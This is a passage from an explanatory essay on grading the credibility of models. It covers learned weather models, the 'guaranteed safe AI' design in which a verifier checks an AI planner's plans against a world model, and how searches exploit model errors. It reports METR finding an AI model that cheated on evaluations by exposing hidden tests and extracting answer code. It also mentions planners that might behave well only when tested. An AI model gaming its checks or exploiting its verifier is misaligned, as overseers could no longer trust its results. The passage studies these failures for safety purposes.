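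A network trained to imitate a detailed simulation is easier to verify, because the simulation defines the right answer and the team can run it at new points. The rover's engineers might find their surrogate within half a degree of the thermal model at a thousand new points. But if the thermal model is itself up to two degrees off, the surrogate could be two and a half degrees from the true temperature.

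Researchers can test learned models without such a target on problems whose general outcome physicists know. Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave the Pangu-Weather network artificial starting conditions, such as steady heating of the tropical air, and found that it responded much as theory predicts. Nobody had programmed in those responses, so they would be emergent behaviour in the FDA's classification of evidence for devices. This evidence supports the claim that the network has captured some of the atmosphere's dynamics, but it doesn't show how large the error in a given forecast will be.

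### Uncertainty without equations

ASME's V&V 20 calculation works as well for a learned model as for any other at a tested point. The numerical uncertainty is usually close to zero, which makes the model's own error easier to isolate.

Monte Carlo sampling can mislead when applied to models learned from data, because it assumes that the model responds to small changes in its inputs as the real system does. Selz and Craig (2023) tested this assumption in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Tiny disturbances grow very quickly at first in the real atmosphere and in detailed physics-based models, but they did not in Pangu-Weather, a neural network. An analyst who varied the network's inputs slightly would therefore overestimate how predictable the weather is.

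Developers can also train a network to produce the spread itself. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), by Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Alet and colleagues, describes GenCast, which generates many possible forecasts from the same starting point. GenCast beat ENS, ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts, in 97.2 per cent of 1,320 comparisons, using a score that penalises forecasts for being either too confident or too vague. That is good evidence that its stated uncertainty was realistic for weather like that of the test year. This test needed a year of real outcomes, which neither the rover nor Drug A would have.

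Another common method is to train several networks and treat the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. This works poorly where all the networks lack the same data. Ten networks trained without data from failed heaters might all predict nearly the same wrong temperature when a heater fails.

### Validation and the missing cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh, Zand and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI weather model performs outside its training data. A "gray swan" here is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The team trained separate versions of the FourCastNet network on data from 1979 to 2015, and for some versions removed cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step scale. It then tested all the versions on Category 5 cyclones from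 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Ordinary global weather | Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Baseline | Baseline |
| No Category 3–5 cyclones anywhere | About as accurate | Could not forecast them accurately |
| No Category 3–5 cyclones in one ocean basin | About as accurate | Some skill in that basin |

The version trained without strong cyclones still predicted that a storm would form, but the team reports that its forecasts tended to level off at around Category 2. It had not learned from weak storms how strong ones develop. The single-basin result is more encouraging, since the network could apply what it had learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to another. A learned model can therefore make predictions for a region with no strong storms in its training data, provided the data include storms of that strength elsewhere.

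Physics-based models don't depend on past examples in this way, because the same equations apply to weak and strong storms, but they have their own weaknesses, including grids too coarse for a cyclone's core. The experiment also used only one type of network and data that the team had deliberately thinned, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer, Zscheischler and colleagues, 2025) compared HRES with several learned models, including GraphCast, on real heat, cold and wind events that broke the records of the training period. Learned models of these kinds beat HRES on average, but HRES was consistently better on the record-breaking events. The learned models tended to predict less extreme weather than occurred, and their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the record.

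The missing cyclones had no visible effect on the average scores, and they might not have affected NASA's grades either. Category 5 storms cover a tiny part of the globe on a few days a year, so the version trained without them could plausibly have reached level 3 for validation on its global scores. It would have fallen short of that level only if the project had listed cyclone strength among the important results.

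The domain of validation is also hard to use for learned models. GraphCast takes in about 470 million numbers for each prediction, and nobody can draw the region that the tests enclose in so many dimensions. Somebody has to choose a few conditions that summarise the inputs, such as storm strength, season and ocean, and report the errors for each. Choosing them requires knowledge of the weather that developers don't need to train the network.

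Teams could use Sun and colleagues' method to test other learned models. A team would hold back the most extreme tenth of its data, train on the rest and measure how fast the errors grow in the part it held back. The rover's engineers, for example, could train a network on chamber nights down to −150 °C and test it at −170 °C before trusting it at −190 °C. They would know not to extrapolate if it failed. A pass would strengthen the case for −190 °C, but the network would still lack the thermal model's radiation law, which holds at both −170 °C and −190 °C.

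## Could the schemes grade the world model used to check an AI-generated plan?

A learned weather model predicts one system, and people can compare each forecast with the weather a few days later. Some AI researchers want a much broader model that would predict how carrying out an AI-written plan would affect the world, so that people could reject dangerous plans before acting on them. An error in such a model could lead people to approve a harmful plan, believing they had checked it.

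### A planner, a world model and a checker

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general design. An AI system writes a plan, and a separate *world model* predicts the plan's effects. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks whether the predicted effects meet the specification. At its strongest, the verifier produces a proof that other people can confirm with a short, simple program. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the road, the weather and the other drivers, and the specification would include rules against causing harm.

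If each plan is checked against a world model, people don't have to understand or trust the planner. Testing the planner directly can miss rare failures, and a planner might behave well only when it detects a test. But the guarantee from a check applies only to the world model. If a proof shows that a car will not hit anyone in the modelled world, people still need a reason to think that the real road is similar enough.

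Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all the future effects that matter to the specification, and that it err on the side of caution where feasible. It can leave out the rest. For example, a model for checking a car's route doesn't need to include the price of wheat.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each approach would provide if people implemented it successfully:

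| Level | World model | Check that the level calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI system's training | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | None |
| 2 | A learned model that generates models of cause and effect | Does it give enough credence to models that people wrote, such as those in the scientific literature? |
| 3 | One or more models of cause and effect, perhaps written with AI help | Human experts audit all of it |
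| 4 | A simplified model of real phenomena | A formal proof that the simplification is faithful to the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | None |

No level in this ranking requires comparing the model with measurements. On NASA's scale, an expert audit of the ideas behind a model counts as conceptual validation, which earns level 1. GraphCast, the learned weather model, is a black-box simulator, so it would rank near the bottom of the table above. Yet it has predicted real weather more accurately than many models that experts could audit line by line. A high level in one ranking therefore doesn't imply a high level in the other.

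Dalrymple and colleagues name accuracy as one of the main challenges for world models written by language models. They concede that even a perfect model of physics would not settle every question. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They also expect people to mix levels, with rigorous models of machinery and weaker models of society. But they rank world models on the assumption that the implementation succeeded. Anyone who has to approve a plan needs to know whether it did, and credibility schemes are designed to assess that.

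### Safeguarded AI changes course

When the paper came out, Dalrymple was directing Safeguarded AI, a research programme on the same idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, backs the programme with £59 million. ARIA (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed guardrails for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. One of the nine teams that began work on applications wants AI agents to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries across Britain's grid. According to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), a lack of safety guarantees has so far kept grid operators from adopting the technique the team is using.

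The programme has since moved away from such uses. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency dropped plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later turned to cybersecurity and cancelled a second round of funding for applications in the physical world, though existing projects continue. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

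Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, still lists energy dispatch and water operations as possible uses, but its newest projects concern software and hardware.

Software is much easier to model. Engineers write the rules it follows, so a model of it can be almost exact. The programme may therefore produce good evidence about proofs by 2027 but rather little about modelling weather, equipment and people, which a plan for a grid or a water supply would need.

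### Grading a plan for a heat wave

Suppose a regional grid serves three million people, and forecasters expect a week with a peak of 41 °C. The hottest day in the operator's records reached 38 °C. An AI planner writes an hourly schedule for the week that sets when power stations run, when batteries charge and when the operator asks customers to use less. The specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance of an unplanned blackout. The world model combines the standard equations for power flow with a demand model trained on ten summers of meter readings. The operator has used this world model for four years to plan ordinary weeks.

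A blackout in such heat could kill people, so the consequence is level V on NASA's matrix. The assessors treat the few days near 38 °C as limited data on the real grid in its real environment. A neighbouring grid went through 41 °C last year and has shared ample records. Together these give influence level 3, and the cell is red. If the assessors decided that a 41 °C week was the same environment as a 38 °C summer, the ten ordinary summers would count as "some" data on the real environment, the influence would fall to level 2 and the cell would turn yellow.

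The table gives the evidence that would earn levels 2 and 4, and the grade this invented model gets. The last column shows which grades rest on an assumption.

| Factor | Evidence for level 2 | Evidence for level 4 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Formal records for most of the data, with an error estimate for every value | Accurate measurements of all the equipment on this grid | 2 | Records for some old transformers are missing |
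| Verification | Documented checks of every part of the software | Reliable end-to-end checks, with every error within requirements | 3 | All the important errors are within requirements |
| Validation | A match with a similar grid on some important outputs | A match with this grid on all outputs, up to 41 °C | 3 | All important outputs match up to 38 °C. *Assumes that this covers enough of the range* |
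| Development review | A formal review by the operator's own engineers | Outside engineers regrade the model and reproduce its results | 3 | Engineers from another grid reviewed it |
| Development management | Formal, approved processes | Measurements of those processes lead to improvements | 3 | The operator measures compliance |
| Use assessment | Earlier plans for moderately different weeks, within the model's limits | Earlier plans for nearly identical weeks, within the tested range | 2 | *Assumes that three extra degrees are a moderate change* |
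| Input pedigree | Formal sources for most inputs, with an error estimate for each | Accurate data from the real system for every input | 2 | The temperature forecast may be too inaccurate at a record high |
| Uncertainty characterisation | Numbers for most sources, and a simplified estimate of their effect | Statistical analysis of every output, using a validated method | 3 | Analysts sampled all known sources. *Assumes that equipment fails no more often at 41 °C than the neighbour's did* |
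| Results robustness | The effects of a few inputs | The effects of most inputs and of many combinations | 3 | Analysts varied 40 per cent of inputs, some in pairs, and found many of the largest effects |
| Use review | A formal review by the operator's staff | Outsiders regrade this use and reproduce the results | 2 | Five days' notice left no time for outsiders |
| Use management | Formal, approved processes | Measurements of those processes lead to improvements | 2 | Nobody measures compliance during emergencies |

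The assumptions are narrow enough to investigate. The operator could ask the neighbouring grid's staff how their transformers behaved at 41 °C, or heat a spare one in a workshop.

The plan also depends on how customers respond to appeals to use less power. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest that the model instead allow a set of possible behaviours, and that the checker confirm that the plan is safe for all of them. Suppose customers would use 10,300 megawatts at the peak and the grid can supply 10,000. Past appeals cut demand by 4 per cent on average, which would lower the peak to about 9,890, so a plan based on the average passes. If the model allows any cut from 1 to 6 per cent, the peak could be about 10,200, and the plan fails until the planner finds another 200 megawatts. The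 operator needs only a range wide enough to include what customers will do, not a theory of why they turn off their air conditioning, and a dozen past appeals give it some basis for choosing that range.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least:

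(1 − ε)ⁿ

The operator can estimate ε from the model's record. Suppose the model made no error large enough to matter in four years, or about 35,000 hours. The same calculation as for Drug A's low-risk patients gives 95 per cent confidence that ε is below about 0.009 per cent. Over 168 hours, the guarantee is at least 98.6 per cent, just short of the 99 per cent that the specification requires.

But 40 of those 168 hours will be hotter than 36 °C, and the record contains only 90 such hours. Even if the model made no errors in them, ε in hot weather could be as high as 3.3 per cent, and the guarantee for those 40 hours alone falls to about 26 per cent. Neighbouring hours also resemble one another, so the record is weaker evidence than its length suggests. The power-flow equations, which have a much longer record than this model, give good reason to expect the plan to do better than 26 per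 cent. But the operator couldn't honestly put 99 per cent on the certificate based on the model's record alone.

### Grading ten years of water reform

Suppose a country of 20 million people asks the same planner for a plan to reform its water supply. The plan raises prices in stages, bans unlicensed pumping from the third year, builds two desalination plants and lets farmers sell their water rights. The specification requires a 99 per cent probability that every town gets at least 50 litres per person per day and that groundwater stays above a set level. The world model, which nobody has used before, has equations for rivers and aquifers and a learned part that predicts how households, farmers and politicians will respond.

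The consequence is again level V, because towns could run out of safe water. There are no data on this country under the reform, although two other countries have tried parts of it. That puts the model between levels 4 and 5 on NASA's influence scale, which has no row for cases with only limited data on similar systems. The ministry's assessors choose level 5, the more cautious, though either level gives a red cell.

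| Factor | Evidence for level 2 | Evidence for level 4 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Formal records for most of the data, with an error estimate for every value | Accurate measurements of all this country's wells, pipes and farms | 1 | Nobody meters most of the private wells |
| Verification | Documented checks of every part of the software | Reliable end-to-end checks, with every error within requirements | 3 | All the important errors are within requirements |
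| Validation | A match with a similar system on some important outputs | A match on all outputs in this country, over the full range of the reform | 2 | River flows match 30 years of gauge readings. *Assumes that the account of how people respond is sound* |
| Development review | A formal review inside the ministry | Outsiders regrade the model and reproduce its results | 2 | *Assumes that the reviewers understood the learned part* |
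| Development management | Formal, approved processes | Measurements of those processes lead to improvements | 3 | The ministry measures compliance |
| Use assessment | Earlier use on a moderately different reform, within the model's limits | Earlier use on a nearly identical reform, within the tested range | 1 | First use. *Assumes that the model's simplifications are acceptable* |
| Input pedigree | Formal sources for most inputs, with an error estimate for each | Accurate data from the real system for every input, including rainfall in ten years' time | 1 | Future energy prices and policies have no error estimates |
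| Uncertainty characterisation | Numbers for most sources, and a simplified estimate of their effect | Statistical analysis of every output, using a validated method | 1 | Analysts can describe doubts about farmers and politics only in words |
| Results robustness | The effects of a few inputs | The effects of most inputs and of many combinations | 3 | Analysts varied 45 per cent of inputs, some in pairs. *Assumes that the country is sensitive to the same things as the model* |
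| Use review | A formal review inside the ministry | Outsiders regrade this use and reproduce the results | 3 | A university team reviewed it |
| Use management | Formal, approved processes | Measurements of those processes lead to improvements | 2 | Formal processes, but nobody measures compliance |

The validation grades of the two models differ by only one level, which badly understates the gap. The water model gets a 2 because that level requires a match on only some of the important outputs, and river flows are among them. Nobody has compared its predictions about farmers with anything. But conceptual validation comes first, so an assessor who doubted its account of farmers' behaviour would have to give the model a 0 on the same evidence.

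The model can't reach level 4 for validation before the decision, because that requires measurements of the country after the reform. It can't reach level 4 for input pedigree either, because that would require future rainfall data. The grid operator has the same problem, since it can't measure next Thursday's temperature in advance.

The method of allowing a set of behaviours is also much harder to apply here. Farmers might use less water, drill illegal wells or persuade the next government to repeal the reform. If the model allows all of these, probably no plan will pass. If the modellers leave some out, the proof holds only if those things don't happen. Ammann suggests that for scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of the economy, it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness, but a consistent water model could still be wrong about how farmers will behave.

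A proof from the checker would improve few of these grades. It would help with uncertainty and robustness, because a proof that covers every value in a range is stronger than thousands of random runs, which can miss a rare combination. A team could also prove that its software solves the equations correctly, which would help with verification. But the water model is already strong on verification and robustness, and its uncertainty grade is low because nobody has numbers to put into a proof. A proof also can't show how much water the unmetered wells take or give a new model a history of earlier uses.

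### Obstacles that the rover's engineers did not face

If officials approve a plan only because the checker passed it, the world model is their only evidence, and NASA rates its influence as controlling. But a red cell doesn't require anyone to refuse the plan. A team can also easily lower the influence to level 4 by adding a second credible model, and NASA's table doesn't require that model to be independent of the first. An AI system could write another world model from the same data in an afternoon, and that model would probably share most of the first one's errors.

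A one-off plan also has no earlier uses, but a trial can sometimes provide one. The water ministry could try the reform in a single river basin for two years, compare the results with the predictions and grade the model again. The comparison would cover prices, pumping and politics together for the first time, and the use assessment for the national plan could rise to 2. The trial would delay the national plan by two years, though, and the other basins might have different crops or weaker inspectors.

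People may also change their behaviour because of the plan. A farmer who hears that a ban on pumping starts in year three has a reason to pump as much as possible in years one and two. Records from before the announcement would not show this, and neither would a trial in which the ban started at once. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which a million safe miles is good evidence that a self-driving car is safe, but could stop being valid if other drivers started to drive more aggressively around such cars. They expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations, and say that people should assume conditions will change.

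An assessor also needs to know where the domain of operation ends to judge whether tests cover a significant part of it. The grid's engineers can list temperatures, loads and equipment failures, and debate whether to add wildfires. Nobody can write a comparable list of the conditions a country might face over ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer for models based on physics. The specification can require that the plan never take the system outside the conditions in which the model is known to be accurate. A grid planner can follow this rule for the load on each line, but not for the weather. For the water plan, the rule would exclude almost any serious reform, because a reform is meant to create conditions that the country hasn't had before.

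Review gets harder when an AI system has written the world model. NASA defines a peer review as an assessment by people of equal technical standing to those responsible for the work, and there may be no such people. Reviewers can confirm a proof without understanding it, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, but they have no such program for checking the world model. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. The programme is funding tools to show them hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

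Reviewers who don't understand a model can still test it on measurements its developers have never had. Meteorologists can judge a neural network this way even if none of them understands how it works. The method would work for the grid, which produces new measurements every hour, but the first real test of the national water plan would come years after its approval.

### Why grading would still help

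Without grades, an official might receive two certificates, one for each plan, both stating a 99 per cent chance of success. The official could not tell from them that one model had been in use for four years, while the other was new and relied on guesses about how farmers would behave. With the grades attached, the official would see four 1s for the water plan and none for the grid plan, and would know to ask about private wells. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Grading would give outsiders an orderly way to check how much evidence supports each belief.

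A stated permissible use would also be more effective here than it usually is in engineering, because software can enforce it. For example, if the operator restricted the model to schedules of up to seven days and temperatures of up to 38 °C, the checker could automatically reject any plan outside those limits.

The heat wave would trigger that rejection, and the operator would fall back on its standard emergency plan, written by people who have never run the grid at 41 °C either. If the model's results carried a placard instead, the operator could accept the AI's schedule one day at a time, compare the predicted loads and temperatures with the readings each evening, and keep the standard plan ready. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitoring, along with a trusted backup system and short approval periods. The grades would help the operator decide what to watch most closely, starting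 with the old transformers.

Officials could also decide in advance when to refuse a plan. For example, they could rule that the checker's approval is not enough for any red-cell plan that has a 0 or a 1 for validation or use assessment. The grid plan would pass this rule and the water plan would not. A refusal would not mean that the water reform was a bad idea. The ministry could still debate it, try it in one basin or adopt the parts that it could easily reverse, but it couldn't cite the proof as the reason for going ahead.

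### Why the grades could mislead

The assessment might also make officials less careful. A table of eleven grades for the water plan looks like the one for a spacecraft part, although several of its grades are opinions. The rule above would have stopped the plan because the use assessment was too low, not because anyone had noticed that the model's validation covered rivers but not people. If the ministry then used the model on one small reform, the use assessment could rise to 2 and the plan would pass, even if nobody had compared the reform's results with the predictions. The grades also don't account for a planner that ends up exploiting the model's errors.

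The word "proof" makes this worse. In the Columbia case, the engineers' caveat about the size of the foam was lost within an hour. The condition that a proof holds only relative to the world model is more abstract and probably easier to lose. Officials who hear that a plan has a mathematical proof and a credibility assessment could reasonably but wrongly conclude that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

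Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could be correct and still not prevent the attacks, because the models behind them left those properties out. However, Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann also points out that people need a reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them. If a repair crew disconnects a line and nobody updates the world model, the operator's proof is valid only for the grid as it was before the disconnection.

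Dalrymple and colleagues themselves address the most general criticism, that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee weakens as the model gets less reliable. That works when the modellers know what they are unsure of and have some basis for a number like ε. The grid operator has such a basis for ordinary weather, but the water ministry has none.

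They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI system powerful enough to be a serious danger would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. A capable system can succeed by correcting its course as it goes, as a sailor can cross an ocean without a long-range weather forecast, but the checker has to predict the outcome before the plan begins. The checker also has to allow for every way the plan could go wrong, while the planner needs only one way to succeed.

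Their last reply is that if nobody can build a good enough model, presumably no method can ensure that the AI system will meet the specification. That may well be true of the water plan, and it is a reason for the ministry to reject the full plan and ask the planner for a smaller one, such as a two-year plan for one river basin, that people can check against measurements before they commit the rest of the country.

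## What happens when a planner searches for plans that the model approves?

NASA's standard and V&V 40 both treat the cases a model is used to assess as given. Nobody at Boeing chose the block of foam that hit Columbia, and the grid operator doesn't choose the weather in a heat wave. A model can be badly wrong about such a case by chance, and tests on similar cases give some idea of how likely that is.

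A planner that searches for high-scoring plans breaks this assumption. It writes many plans, scores each one with the world model and submits the highest-scoring one. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the search favours both kinds. This happens even if nobody meant the planner to deceive and the planner has no information about where the model's errors are.

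### How much a search inflates the score

Suppose the grid operator's planner writes 1,000 schedules for the heat wave, and the world model predicts how much spare capacity each would leave at the peak. In reality, every schedule would leave 100 megawatts. The model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, s, of 50 megawatts. The operator requires 200 spare megawatts, so it should reject every schedule.

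If the operator checked one schedule picked at random, the model would have to be wrong by 2s to pass it, which has a chance of about 2.3 per cent. But the planner submits the schedule with the largest error in its favour. The chance that all n errors are below x standard deviations is:

Φ(x)ⁿ

Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. For 1,000 schedules and x = 3.2, the result is about a half, so the largest error has about an even chance of exceeding 3.2s. The table gives the average largest error. Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the figure for ten plans, and an approximation in *Extreme Value Theory 3* closely matches the larger figures.

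| Plans scored | Average overrating of the winner | Predicted spare capacity | Real spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 10 | 1.5s | 177 MW | 100 MW |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 262 MW | 100 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 343 MW | 100 MW |

A verifier that only accepts or rejects plans has the same weakness. If errors in the world model lead the verifier to approve one in 10,000 unsafe plans, a planner that alters and resubmits each rejected plan would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to get an unsafe plan approved. The proof for that plan would be valid, since it concerns only the modelled world.

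Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which considers analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the recommended option is too high on average. Ben-Haim's short proof compares the recommended option with the truly best one. The recommended option's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is at most as high. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does, and the best option's estimate is right on average.

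The model overrates the winning plan less when the plans differ in true quality. With three equally good options, the winner is expected to fall short of its estimate by 0.85s, where s is the standard deviation of the model's errors. If the options' true values are one s apart, the expected shortfall is 0.54s. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) gives this figure in place of the original paper's 0.22s. If the true quality of 1,000 schedules varied as much as the model's errors, the model would overrate the winner by about 2.3s, but the winner would also be about 2.3s better than the average schedule. The search would still be worth doing, though it would deliver only half of the predicted improvement.

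Correlated errors also reduce the effect, at least in this calculation. If the model underestimates demand by the same amount in every schedule, the error doesn't change which schedule wins. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors of any two schedules, the selection effect halves, to 1.6s. The shared error remains, and scoring the schedule again with the same model won't reveal it. Errors that only similar plans share are more dangerous. If the model overrates one old transformer, every schedule that relies on that transformer scores a little better, and a planner that improves its schedules step by step will move towards relying on it heavily.

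Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are more common than on a bell curve, make the overrating much larger. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that the overrating grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans, but only for errors with tails about as thin as a bell curve's. If errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same s, the model overrates the winner of 1,000 plans by about 8s and the winner of a million by about 81s. A model with a rare software fault could have errors like these.

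Random tests are a poor way to find such a fault. If it affects one plan in 10,000, a test of 300 random plans will miss it 97 per cent of the time, while a search through a million plans will encounter it about 100 times. Ma and Zhao show that a model can have almost perfect average accuracy and still pick the worst candidate. The grid operator's four years without a serious error are therefore weaker evidence than they seem if its own staff wrote the plans for those years.

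### Planners that found their model's errors

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the control literature already used the word "exploit" for this problem in 1996, and the phrase "model exploitation" caught on after two papers on learned models in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, Boney and colleagues showed a case in which a plan's real result got worse as the search went on, while its predicted result stayed high.

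*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often plans that a world model approves actually work, using models that other researchers had released. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from around those. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round. The plans solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted results kept improving over the first 30 rounds, even though the success rate was lower at round 30 than at round 11.

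They traced the failures to the training data. In the images the agent moved two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both, so it predicted that an action would change the position by only half the true amount, and the search found plans with oversized actions that exploited this error. Because the model's error on its validation data was normal, a credibility assessment could easily have given it a good validation grade. The data pedigree grade would have reflected the fault only if someone had compared the positions with the images.

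The model's own output didn't show which plans would fail either. Tian and colleagues tried to use the predicted closeness to the goal to tell failed plans from successful ones, and did no better than guessing. The predicted endings of the failed plans looked as realistic as those of the successful ones.

Not every planner has this problem, because an imperfect model doesn't always contain errors that are both large and easy to find. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point in the search, and six lost at most 8 per cent. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample at random, to see whether the stronger optimisers exploited the model more. Every planner's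 predictions were too high by nearly the same amount, about 2 points of reward, so the choice of optimiser mattered little.

In principle, though, a model nearly always has some error that a planner could exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if some strategy does better than another in the model but worse in the real world. For problems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that on any broad set of strategies, a model either ranks them all correctly, rates them all equal, or is exploitable. This holds even if the set contains only strategies close to the best. The reversal may be too small to matter, so the theorem doesn't show that planning with imperfect models is hopeless.

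Similar failures occur when the learned model only scores designs. In *WingBench* (2026), Yang, Xia and colleagues let optimisers and AI agents search for aircraft wings using a learned model that scores a wing in about a second. The searchers could also request a limited number of detailed airflow simulations, each taking about 30 processor-core hours. Of 6,629 requests, 4,009 returned no score, mostly because the software couldn't build a mesh around the wing or the flow calculation didn't finish. The software meshed 999 of 1,000 wings that had already worked in the learned model's source data. The learned model often gave high scores in regions where the simulation was unreliable. Some of the gap has other causes, since one optimiser didn't use the learned model and the search space was deliberately wide. A failed simulation also doesn't prove that the wing would fail in the air.

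An agent can also look for faults in its test on purpose. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

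METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The faults were in the test environment, not in a world model, and extracting hidden answers is more deliberate than choosing the best of 1,000 schedules. But a capable planner that can query or inspect its checker could both choose the best-scoring plan and deliberately exploit the checker, and the bell-curve calculation gives no upper limit on the damage from deliberate exploitation.

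### Which remedies hold up

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on the same two tasks. In the second one, a robot arm has to move a cube.

| What they changed | Problems solved, door task | Problems solved, cube task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one search of 30 rounds) | 39% | 64% |
| Kept actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Stopped the search early | 56% | 68% |
| Penalised plans on which five models disagreed | 61% | not tested |
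| Penalised plans that didn't match their own predictions | 76% | 79% |
| Carried out a plan, observed the result and planned again | 88% | 70% |

On the door task, the last row also used shorter searches of ten rounds, so planning again doesn't deserve all the credit.

Engineers who optimise a design with a fast model usually re-check the winner with a better one, then build and test it. The re-check works well against the selection effect because the second model's errors played no part in choosing the winner. If those errors are independent of the first model's, they favour the winner only by chance. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends such a fresh calculation for clinical trial designs, even when the search itself used simulations. But if engineers re-check the 100 best designs and choose the best again, they have started a new search,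 and they will overrate the winner by about 2.5 times the second model's error. That is tolerable if the second model is five times more accurate than the first, and a physical test of the final design can catch the remaining error, but no such test exists for the national water plan.

Penalties make a plan score worse where the model is uncertain. They depend on the uncertainty estimate being high where the model's errors are, and the search will also find plans for which that estimate is too low. In the door task, penalising disagreement among five models helped, but probably less than it could have, because the models apparently learned from the same faulty positions. The more successful penalty used a small network to infer which actions should have caused the predicted movements, and compared these with the planned actions. But in one combination where the original planner was already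 sound, this penalty lowered the success rate from 67 to 52 per cent.

Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction: analysts should move each estimate towards the value they expected before the analysis. For the 1,000 schedules that varied as much as the model's errors, the operator would halve the winner's predicted advantage. Ben-Haim asks where analysts would get the probability distributions this requires.

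Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the amount by which the top-scoring plan out of 1,000 is overrated, from 3.2s to 1.6s. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the overrating falls only to 2.6s. The errors of two models built from the same data might be even more correlated, so the operator should ask where a second model's data and assumptions came from before treating it as an independent check.

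The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans searched, so cutting the search from a million plans to 1,000 reduces it by only a third, and the planner may miss much better plans. The operator also can't count the plans that the planner compared internally, only those that reach the checker. Limiting where the planner searches is more useful. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps a robot's search close to the actions of its existing controller, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model without eliminating it. The operator could similarly allow only changes to schedules that its staff have run before.

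It can also limit how far ahead the plan reaches. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a rule of thumb for this. Suppose each hour of a plan earns a score from 0 to 1, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one hour. Then the model cannot reverse the ranking of two strategies by more than a gap g in both directions, as long as the planning horizon in hours is below:

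√(g / δ)

With a gap of 1 and the operator's estimate of δ from its four-year record, 0.009 per cent, the horizon is about 105 hours, which is shorter than the week the operator wants to plan. With the hot-weather estimate of 3.3 per cent, it is between five and six hours. Both horizons are too long, because δ is the model's worst error in any situation a plan could create, and the record covers only situations that arose.

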